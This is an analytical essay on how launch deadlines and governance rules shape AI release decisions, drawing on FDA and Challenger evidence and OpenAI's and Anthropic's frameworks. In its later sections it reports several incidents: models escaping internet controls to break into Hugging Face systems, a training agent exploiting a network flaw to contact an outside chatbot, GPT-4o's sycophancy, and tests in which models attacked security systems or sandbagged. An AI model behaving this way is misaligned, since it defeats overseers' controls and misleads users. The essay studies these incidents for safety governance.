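A later study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 again found that those approved near the deadline had more safety events, at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, HealthDay reported. This study also counted FDA safety communications, which are often less serious than a withdrawal. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than others, so a short review isn't necessarily a bad one. Perhaps straightforward drugs get through quickly and doubtful ones take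 until the deadline. If so, the near-deadline drugs might have had more problems however long the review took.

It seems more likely than not that these deadlines harmed safety somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. There is also some evidence of how this might happen. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Labels tell doctors about dangerous doses and combinations, so a hurried one can make a good drug more harmful. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines began, but it was unclear whether it consulted them less on the near-deadline drugs in particular. Labeling and consulting advisers both come late in the process, as we would expect from the ten-week example.

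### Deadlines that nobody set

People may also rush to meet dates that have no official importance. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators approve unusually many drugs in December. The month accounts for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in the other places they studied (the EU, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea), compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surge in the last ten days of each month. They rise before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

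Cohen and colleagues think this happens because regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break. Formal targets don't explain it, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September and its review clock starts whenever an application arrives.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The European estimate is fairly precise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 32 percent, but the American interval runs from about zero to 50 percent. In years when December had a larger share of the approvals, the drugs approved that month also had more reports per drug.

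Confounding is less of a worry here than with the formal deadlines, because being under review in December doesn't itself make a drug riskier. The December drugs were no more novel than others, which suggests that regulators weren't saving difficult cases for the end of the year. Nor is there evidence that companies timed risky applications to fall due in December, since US drugs with deadlines that month had no more reports than usual. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, but the American results held when Cohen and colleagues controlled for market size.

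Unlike the parole study, this research suggests that hurried reviewers lean towards approval. Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons. Approvals count as visible output, whereas nobody sees the harm a rejection prevents. Companies and patients protest against rejections, and the damage from a bad approval may take years to emerge. The FDA also approves about 60 percent of applications, which may make approval the default.

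Most of these reasons would apply to an AI launch too. But the data don't include the dates of rejections, so regulators may simply approve and reject more applications in December. The extra adverse effects are better evidence of lax approval than the December surge in approvals.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even lax approval could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths, and they couldn't measure how many patients benefited. In any case, a regulator that wanted a lower standard would have no reason to apply it only before the holidays.

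### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The official inquiry, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, described a schedule much like the ten-week example. NASA fixed each launch date 15 months ahead. If one group finished late, the next started late, which left less time for the last stage. If a change came too late, extra staff couldn't help, because each stage needed the results of the one before.

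The last stage in this chain was the crew's training. For one mission planned for later in 1986, astronauts would have had to average 33 hours in the simulator to finish in time. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield called this "ridiculous" and said that somebody would finally have had to demand a delay. Many contract workers at the launch site were also working 72 hours a week or more, and investigators cited fatigue as a major factor in a serious fuelling incident three weeks before the disaster.

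The decision to launch Challenger went wrong in a different way. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. On a conference call, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

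The evidence was suggestive but thin. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the 53°F flight, but also, to a lesser extent, on one at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, but said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and thought the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

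Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They came back and recommended launching, saying the data were inconclusive.

Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. Lund agreed that the roles had switched and said he hadn't noticed at the time. No engineer could have met that standard, because earlier flights had survived damage to the seals. Under the usual practice, the same inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

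Factors other than the launch date also contributed to the decision. The commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials with the final say never heard about the engineers' objections, and concluded that they probably wouldn't have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. Thiokol had at first wanted to wait only until around noon, a short delay, but the consequences of waiting looked much larger once Mulloy treated the request as a rule for every future launch.

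### Reports of shortened testing at AI companies

The clearest case of a launch date limiting the time for tests at an AI company is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that leaders had set the date and that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One person it interviewed said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its testing team said the team had finished the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

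The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch the model before a Google conference, and that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's limit for persuasiveness. But OpenAI's published assessment, from August 2024, rated this risk as medium, which was low enough for release under its rules.

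If the Journal's account is right, the lack of time led to the wrong result on at least one test. Even if OpenAI's account is right and a week was enough to reach the correct answer, the company had committed itself to a date before it could know that. Staff would have found it very awkward to report a failure two days before the event.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The same month, METR, an outside evaluator, said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and that more effort might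 have revealed greater abilities.

OpenAI's reply about efficiency could well be correct. A test that a computer runs overnight may provide as much evidence as one that took people two weeks in 2023. Automation helps less when skilled people need time to find an ability that nobody thought to test for, like those that took two months to find in GPT-4. The number of days is a poor measure by itself. It would be more useful to know which planned tests the company shortened or dropped, and whether it ran the rest on the version it released.

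These reports rely mostly on unnamed insiders, and people who feel rushed may be more likely to talk to journalists. They also mostly concern one company and don't show that it would have decided differently with more time. Companies also don't always stick to a planned launch date. As Ray reported, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch.

### Protecting the time for the last check

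The most direct remedy is a minimum testing period that starts when testers receive the finished model and its safeguards. With a three-week minimum, the launch in the ten-week example would move to week 12 and the third check would go ahead. The period should restart if developers make a substantial change, since otherwise they could start it early by handing over an early version.

A minimum period can't ensure that testers use the time well. The finding that quick FDA reviews had fewer safety events is a reason not to treat length as a goal. It would be better to require the company to finish a list of tests, and to set a minimum time only for work that is hard to hurry, such as open-ended attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. A company that adopts such a rule alone may lose ground to its rivals, so the rule will be easier to keep if they all adopt it.

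The company could also announce the date only after the results are in. In the example, this would keep the cost of a fortnight's delay at 0.2B, so waiting for the third check would remain the sensible choice. But customers and partners need notice, so the company might have to promise them a season instead of a day. Some pressure would also remain. Regulators rush in December although nobody tells them to, and AI staff will know when a rival's conference is or when the quarter ends.

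The number of launches matters as well as their dates. After Challenger, the commission recommended that NASA set a flight rate "consistent with its resources", according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. An AI company that plans several launches in a month with one testing team may have to shorten the tests for some of them, even if each date looks reasonable by itself.

For rushed approvals, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators would review the drug again after the holiday, before it goes on sale. They also suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the recent average, but that would be of little use to a company with only a few models. The holding tank is more promising, because a company could keep its launch event but give access only to a limited group until the last check is finished. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone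 can download, since the company couldn't take it back.

The burden of proof should be on the people who want to release. In the earlier example of repeated testing, a model that failed a check once and then passed had a 56 percent chance of being unsafe. Nobody could have proved that it was dangerous, so a committee that required proof of danger to block a release would have released it with a risk more than ten times the threshold.

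Moving the burden of proof to the people who want to launch will hold back some models that are safe enough to release, especially if people start to demand certainty. Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, just as Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail. The people who want to launch should instead have to show that the risk is below a threshold set in advance, and explain what any unfinished test might have found. This rule is most useful late in the evening before a launch, if somebody in the meeting has the authority to insist on it.

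## What AI companies' rules say about the last decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, has that authority. Companies publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they test for, what safeguards they require and who decides on release. OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers the risks the company considers most serious. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

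### Who can refuse a release at OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a decision at OpenAI goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper research, such as red teaming by experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also considers a report on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
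4. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it if necessary.

The advisory group has influence but no veto. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can decide without the group, so members can't stop a release by refusing to reach a view. This makes sense when a model must be withdrawn quickly because of an urgent danger, but the rule also lets leadership approve releases without the group.

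Only the board can overrule the chief executive. A release doesn't need the board's approval, so the board can prevent a doubtful one only if it hears about the case before launch. After launch, it could order the company to withdraw the model but couldn't undo any harm already done.

The final decision therefore belongs to someone who has probably supported the model for months and may have promised it to customers. The research on escalation suggests that people in this position judge bad news poorly. But a chief executive can accept the cost of a delay, which a more junior person might be afraid to do.

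A company could instead give a safety official the power to refuse a release and let only the board overrule it. The official would probably hold back too many models, because people would blame the official for an accident but not for the benefits lost by holding a model back. Too much caution may be the better mistake to risk when the harms are twenty times as large as the benefits. But the official would have little independence if the chief executive could replace them before the next launch.

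### Which protections the rules contain

The earlier sections suggested several ways to protect a late decision. The table compares them with OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Protection | What OpenAI has committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed before the results | Test scores, set in advance, that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold | How much weight the scores get against other evidence |
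| A safety margin | An "appropriate" margin when accepting risk | How large the margin is |
| Written reasons | A justification for accepting the risk, with foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold | How quickly the company must act if those conditions arise |
| Deciders separate from builders | A review by the advisory group | Whether its members, or the chief executive, backed the model |
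| Independent judgements | The option of asking outside experts for an opinion | Whether members record their own views before a discussion |
| Minimum testing time | None | How long testers get with the finished model |
| Limits on late rule changes | Review of proposed changes, and board oversight of major ones | Whether a change can apply to a model already in testing |

A safety margin offers little protection if the rules don't specify its size. Suppose the release threshold is a 4.8 percent chance that a model is unsafe, and the committee estimates the chance at 4 percent. A margin of one percentage point lowers the threshold to 3.8 percent, so the company should hold the model, but a margin of half a point lowers it only to 4.3 percent, so the company should release it. A committee that chooses the margin after seeing the estimate can reach either result while following the rules.

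The written justification is more promising. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that judgement. The second part may matter more, because people who write only a defence of a decision could become more attached to it. It also has to be specific enough to show when to reconsider, such as "an outside tester gets past the biology filter in under ten hours" rather than "new evidence of misuse", which could mean almost anything. These wordings are only examples, but a committee could agree on a similarly specific condition before launch with almost no effort.

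For models covered by European law, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. The company doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could apply often at a company that launches models every few weeks. But the older model might stay in use, and it doesn't become safer because a successor is planned. OpenAI separately promises to update the report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, which should cover the most serious problems.

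The lack of a minimum testing period is probably the easiest gap to close. OpenAI has a fast track for its advisory group when a danger develops quickly, but no rule that slows the group down when a launch date is close. The company might reasonably object that some updates need only an afternoon of automated tests, so a minimum could apply only to models that cross or approach a new threshold.

### Fixed scores or holistic judgement

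OpenAI sets its indicative scores in advance, but they don't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" about that from all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

There are good reasons not to follow test scores mechanically, since a company that did would release a dangerous model whenever the test missed the danger. A test might contain errors, or a model might do badly on it because the testers used poor tools. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it. It also says it is studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

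Fixed scores have the advantage that nobody can reinterpret them after seeing the results. In the truck valve experiment, people gave less weight to factors with disappointing results, and a committee could do the same with a worrying test. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a company kept to a number than whether it used good judgement.

The choice depends partly on which way experts' judgement can change the verdict. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have crossed a dangerous threshold. The score flags 16 of them and 8 of the other 80. Missing a dangerous model does 20 units of harm, and wrongly flagging a harmless one does 1, through delays and unnecessary safeguards. Experts can add flags, which catches 2 more dangerous models but also flags 4 more harmless ones. They can also remove flags, which clears 6 harmless models and 2 dangerous ones.

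| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 4 | 8 | 88 |
| Experts can only add flags | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| Experts can only remove flags | 6 | 2 | 122 |
| Experts can do both | 4 | 6 | 86 |

In this invented example, letting experts add and remove flags freely is hardly better than following the score, even though they are right about most of the flags they remove. If a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, removing flags helps only when the experts clear more than twenty harmless models for each dangerous one. Letting them add flags but not remove them works much better. A company might therefore let its advisory group add a flag on suspicion but require strong new evidence, such as a repeat of the test by outsiders, to remove one.

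OpenAI's written rules don't make this distinction. If the automated tests stay below their indicative scores, the group may conclude that the model hasn't crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. But if a score is high, the group can ask for deeper research before reaching a conclusion.

In practice, OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious than this, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's forthcoming Astra model as an example. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this only as something OpenAI has done, and doesn't commit the company to doing it every time. Making it a rule would help most in doubtful cases, where a committee's mood can most affect the result.

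A similar problem arises with safeguards. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be, but the framework doesn't set the level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that this requirement isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance the company needs. Filters that stop 90 percent and 99.9 percent of dangerous requests could both pass, although the first lets through a hundred times as many.

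That criticism seems right, though a number written in 2025 might have been wrong for the attacks people were trying in late 2026. The company could set the number for each model after designing the safeguards but before anyone tests them. It could then adapt to new threats without adjusting its standard to fit the test results.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's rules also allow it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

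This can be reasonable, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. In the earlier example, if a rival's release halves the harm that OpenAI's model would add, the threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent.

But a rival's model also provides many of the same benefits. If it also halves the benefit that OpenAI's model adds, the threshold returns to 4.8 percent. A committee under pressure could easily count the reduction in added harm and forget the reduction in added benefit. A weaker standard is justified only if the rival's model has reduced the added harm more than the added benefit, which won't always be true. Criminals might still prefer the newer model because it is more capable or easier to use.

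Several developers could also make the same argument. If five companies each add 5 percent to total risk, and each considers its own share too small to matter, together they add 25 percent. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but it compares OpenAI with the least careful company.

The main concern for a late gate is that staff will most want to release their own model when a rival has just launched one. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards after a rival's release are sensible, but the people who judge whether OpenAI has met them also decide on the release. A company could apply any adjustment only to models that have not yet entered final testing. If the rival's release has really changed the level of risk, the case for an adjustment should still hold a few weeks later. Much of the harm from the delay would be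 lost market share, which matters more to the company than to anyone the safeguards protect.

### Changing the rules while a model waits

A threshold offers less protection if the company can rewrite it shortly before a decision. Frameworks have to change, because new models can do things nobody anticipated. But a company learns most about the faults in its rules when a particular model has exposed them.

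OpenAI was in this position in 2026. In its April 2025 framework, the company said it expected to revise the rules before any model reached the "Critical" level, and it required a halt to further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified a model at the Critical level under the existing rules.

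Late changes can make rules stricter. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that samples every unit of text its most capable models process, and required it for their reinforcement learning. Constantin estimates that this uses about 20 percent more computing power. It would make no sense to forbid a company from adding protection because a model was already in testing.

Anthropic has often revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. New versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Between its two most recent risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons, and changed its governance and review arrangements. Three versions in ten weeks could mean that the company is learning quickly or that it changes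 its standards too easily. The number of revisions doesn't show which, because a revision can tighten or loosen the rules. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each version, so outsiders can see what it changed.

OpenAI promises to publish major changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its reasons, within 30 days, which may be too late to affect a particular release. In September 2026 it launched several models in less than that time. It could therefore change a rule, apply it to a model and release the model before anyone outside knew about the change. OpenAI does present major updates to the board committee for oversight, which provides some protection.

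It would be better for companies to judge any model already in testing by whichever version of the rules is stricter. Sometimes the older version would be plainly mistaken, and the company would hold back a model for no good reason. The board could allow exceptions in such cases, provided it published its reasons before the release.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies' own policies are voluntary, but these laws could make it harder for companies to skip a step when a launch is close.

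The legal framework also covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would meet the legal threshold but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

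For models within the legal framework's scope, OpenAI undertakes not only to withhold those that remain too risky but also to:

- write a report on the model's risks and the measures that reduce them;
- assess the framework itself at least once a year;
- draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code.

The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, also oversees these risks for European purposes. Its directors could ask awkward questions, but they aren't outsiders and may find it hard to oppose a launch that the parent company has already announced elsewhere.

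These duties improve the record of a decision more than they constrain the decision. OpenAI still judges what level of risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin to use and when it has enough evidence. But a committee that expects a regulator to read its reasons may review the file more carefully. It might also write more defensively and leave out the doubts that a later investigator would most want to see.

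OpenAI checks for harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, mainly after release, because it considers monitoring a model in use better suited to this risk than testing it beforehand. It removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, so GPT-4o's persuasiveness result, which newspapers disputed, would no longer count towards a threshold. Monitoring can only detect a campaign that has already begun, though OpenAI may be right that laboratory tests predict manipulation badly.

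Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. A requirement should be especially valuable at the final gate, because sunk costs and launch dates are most likely to weaken a developer's willingness. The requirement would have to specify when companies must withhold a model, though, because a company that only has to explain a release can comply by explaining it well.

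### Decisions that come before the final gate

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No release committee would have considered the model mainly responsible, because it was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

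Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The important mistake came long before any release decision, and a perfect final gate wouldn't have corrected it.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that it reviews both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. If the evidence doesn't meet its standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the lesson from Challenger would suggest. But according to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may review these decisions but doesn't have to, so a model could pass an earlier stage without the group's review.

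Internal use is already a big step, because the models employees use can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code, its internal messages and parts of its infrastructure. Before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests how a model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for public users.

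How much evidence a company needs before internal use depends on how much harm the model could do there. In the earlier example, a model that has passed only one check has a 9.5 percent chance of being unsafe, about twice the threshold for public release. If internal use could do five times as much harm as good, the threshold for internal use would be 16.7 percent, and the company could reasonably let staff use the model while testing continued. If it could do ten times as much harm as good, the threshold would be 9.1 percent, and the company should wait. Giving a model access to source code could easily raise the ratio from five to ten.

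Some dangers may even be greater inside the company. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. Deliberate misuse is more likely to come from outside, because most people who want help with a weapon don't work at an AI company. The final gate is therefore still the main control on misuse, but it matters much less for models that might act harmfully by themselves.

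Earlier gates avoid some of the problems of late ones because the company has spent less, usually hasn't announced a release date and can still change the model easily. But it also has less evidence. Early approval can make the final decision harder too, because staff may come to rely on a model they have used every day for two months. The final reviewers should use what the company learned during that time, such as any alerts from monitoring, but shouldn't count the early approval as further evidence. OpenAI reviews alerts from internal use before a public release, 日本時事新聞 reports.

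OpenAI wants to require safety documentation during training. Ideally, this would be a safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those industries will be difficult, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

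A company with many such runs will give its reviewers a queue of similar cases instead of one large decision every few weeks. The evidence on tired nurses and mammogram readers would be more relevant to these reviews than to the final gate, and approval might become routine. The company could reserve full reviews for runs that might produce a substantial new ability, and let staff approve the others against a short list of conditions. That would limit the workload, but it relies on people recognising which runs are dangerous, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

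Other early decisions have to happen within minutes. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People probably take longer than that to give the order, so staff on duty need the authority to act without waiting for a meeting.

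### Getting bad news to the people who decide

Even an impartial decision-maker can't act on a problem nobody has reported. In the earlier example of four reviewers, two had found something wrong, but each saw only the others' votes. OpenAI's rules partly address this. The company documents the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A tester could use this to find out whether her doubts had reached the group, but she would have to ask before the launch to make any difference.

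Dividing the work between teams can make it harder to see the risks together. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved its work into existing teams. OpenAI denied this. It said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that different people are responsible for different risks.

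Specialists may well judge their own subject better than a general team would, but a model could be slightly worrying in all three areas without alarming any of the three leaders. Suppose each leader puts the chance of a serious problem at 2 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 5.9 percent, above the 4.8 percent threshold. Someone has to combine the estimates, and a summary in which three teams each report an acceptable risk would hide that need.

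Outside evaluators may find it easier to deliver bad news, since their careers don't depend on the launch. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangements also cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

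These evaluators could help with several of the problems in earlier sections. They haven't championed the model, and they may hear doubts that employees would hesitate to raise with a manager. But they may adopt the company's view after months in its offices, or worry about losing access. A report published after a launch can inform the public and influence the next decision, but it can't change the decision to launch. Companies should therefore let evaluators send their findings directly to the final decider and the board before a release, rather than through a summary by the product team.

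Employees also need to feel able to talk to the evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

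The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. OpenAI needs such rules because test results may include instructions for dangerous attacks, and because it could hardly give outsiders deep access if staff ignored the agreed limits.

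The dismissals could still affect future release decisions, whichever account is more accurate. Suppose five employees each notice the same serious flaw, and each has a 50 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 97 percent. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 67 percent, and the decider would hear nothing in about a third of such cases. Real employees influence one another, so the actual drop could be larger or smaller.

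Companies can reduce staff's fear of speaking up by stating in advance what they may tell an evaluator. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have policies for reporting breaches of their safety rules, and Anthropic says its policy also covers retaliation. But someone worried about a weak test may not know whether it breaks any rule. A policy that also protected honest doubts about the evidence would be more useful in the week before a launch.

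## AI release decisions on record

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers had said that something felt wrong with it. Three decisions from 2026 are also partly on record: Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards, and OpenAI then refused to release the next version.

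The useful questions about each decision are what the deciders knew, what they had spent, how close they were to launch, and what they would have lost by holding back. The answers are incomplete, but they make some of the suspected mechanisms look more likely than others.

### The GPT-4o update

The update reached all ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

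Before the launch, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new version before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

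The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on it.

To see how much this could matter in the earlier example, suppose one update in five has a serious problem, and the decider believes that the automated tests and the A/B test each pass 95 percent of sound updates and 40 percent of faulty ones. Suppose experts are also three times as likely to have doubts about a faulty update as about a sound one. After two passes and an expert's doubt, the decider will put the chance of a serious problem at 11.7 percent. If neither test can detect sycophancy, the passes provide no evidence and the chance is 42.9 percent.

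A company can withdraw an update within days, so it can reasonably accept more risk than with a dangerous new ability. If a faulty update does five times as much harm as a sound one does good, release is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is below 16.7 percent. A decision-maker who trusts the tests will release the update, while one who sees what they miss will hold it, even if neither is tired or attached to the project.

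However, even the trusting decider should have wanted another test. Suppose OpenAI could have built one that passed 95 percent of sound updates and 20 percent of faulty ones. Running it first would have been worthwhile unless the combined loss from the extra work and the delay exceeded about 0.43B, where B is the benefit of a sound update. The previous version was already in use, so the loss from a week's delay would probably have been far smaller.

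OpenAI describes the choice differently, as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This puts the burden of proof on the people with doubts, much as NASA and Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. At OpenAI the doubts did reach the people deciding, so better reporting wouldn't have helped. They needed a rule for handling doubts that nobody could yet measure.

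Sunk costs are a poor explanation. The update was further training of an existing model, one of five major updates in about a year, so OpenAI had probably spent little on it compared with a new model. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, but there may have been one, since a company has little reason to volunteer such details.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. The change seems sensible, but how many good updates it blocks depends on how often testers doubt them. If testers feel that one good update in five is slightly off, a company that held every doubtful update would hold back a fifth of its good ones. It would do better to respond to a doubt by designing a specific test.

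### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in early August 2026 because the model might be extremely good at cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met its "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

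Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the material in training, so the testers built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

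After that, there was little doubt about what the model could do, and the decision depended on its safeguards. OpenAI reported these results:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into forbidden cyber help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.
- In simulations that tempted a model to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time. Astra never did.

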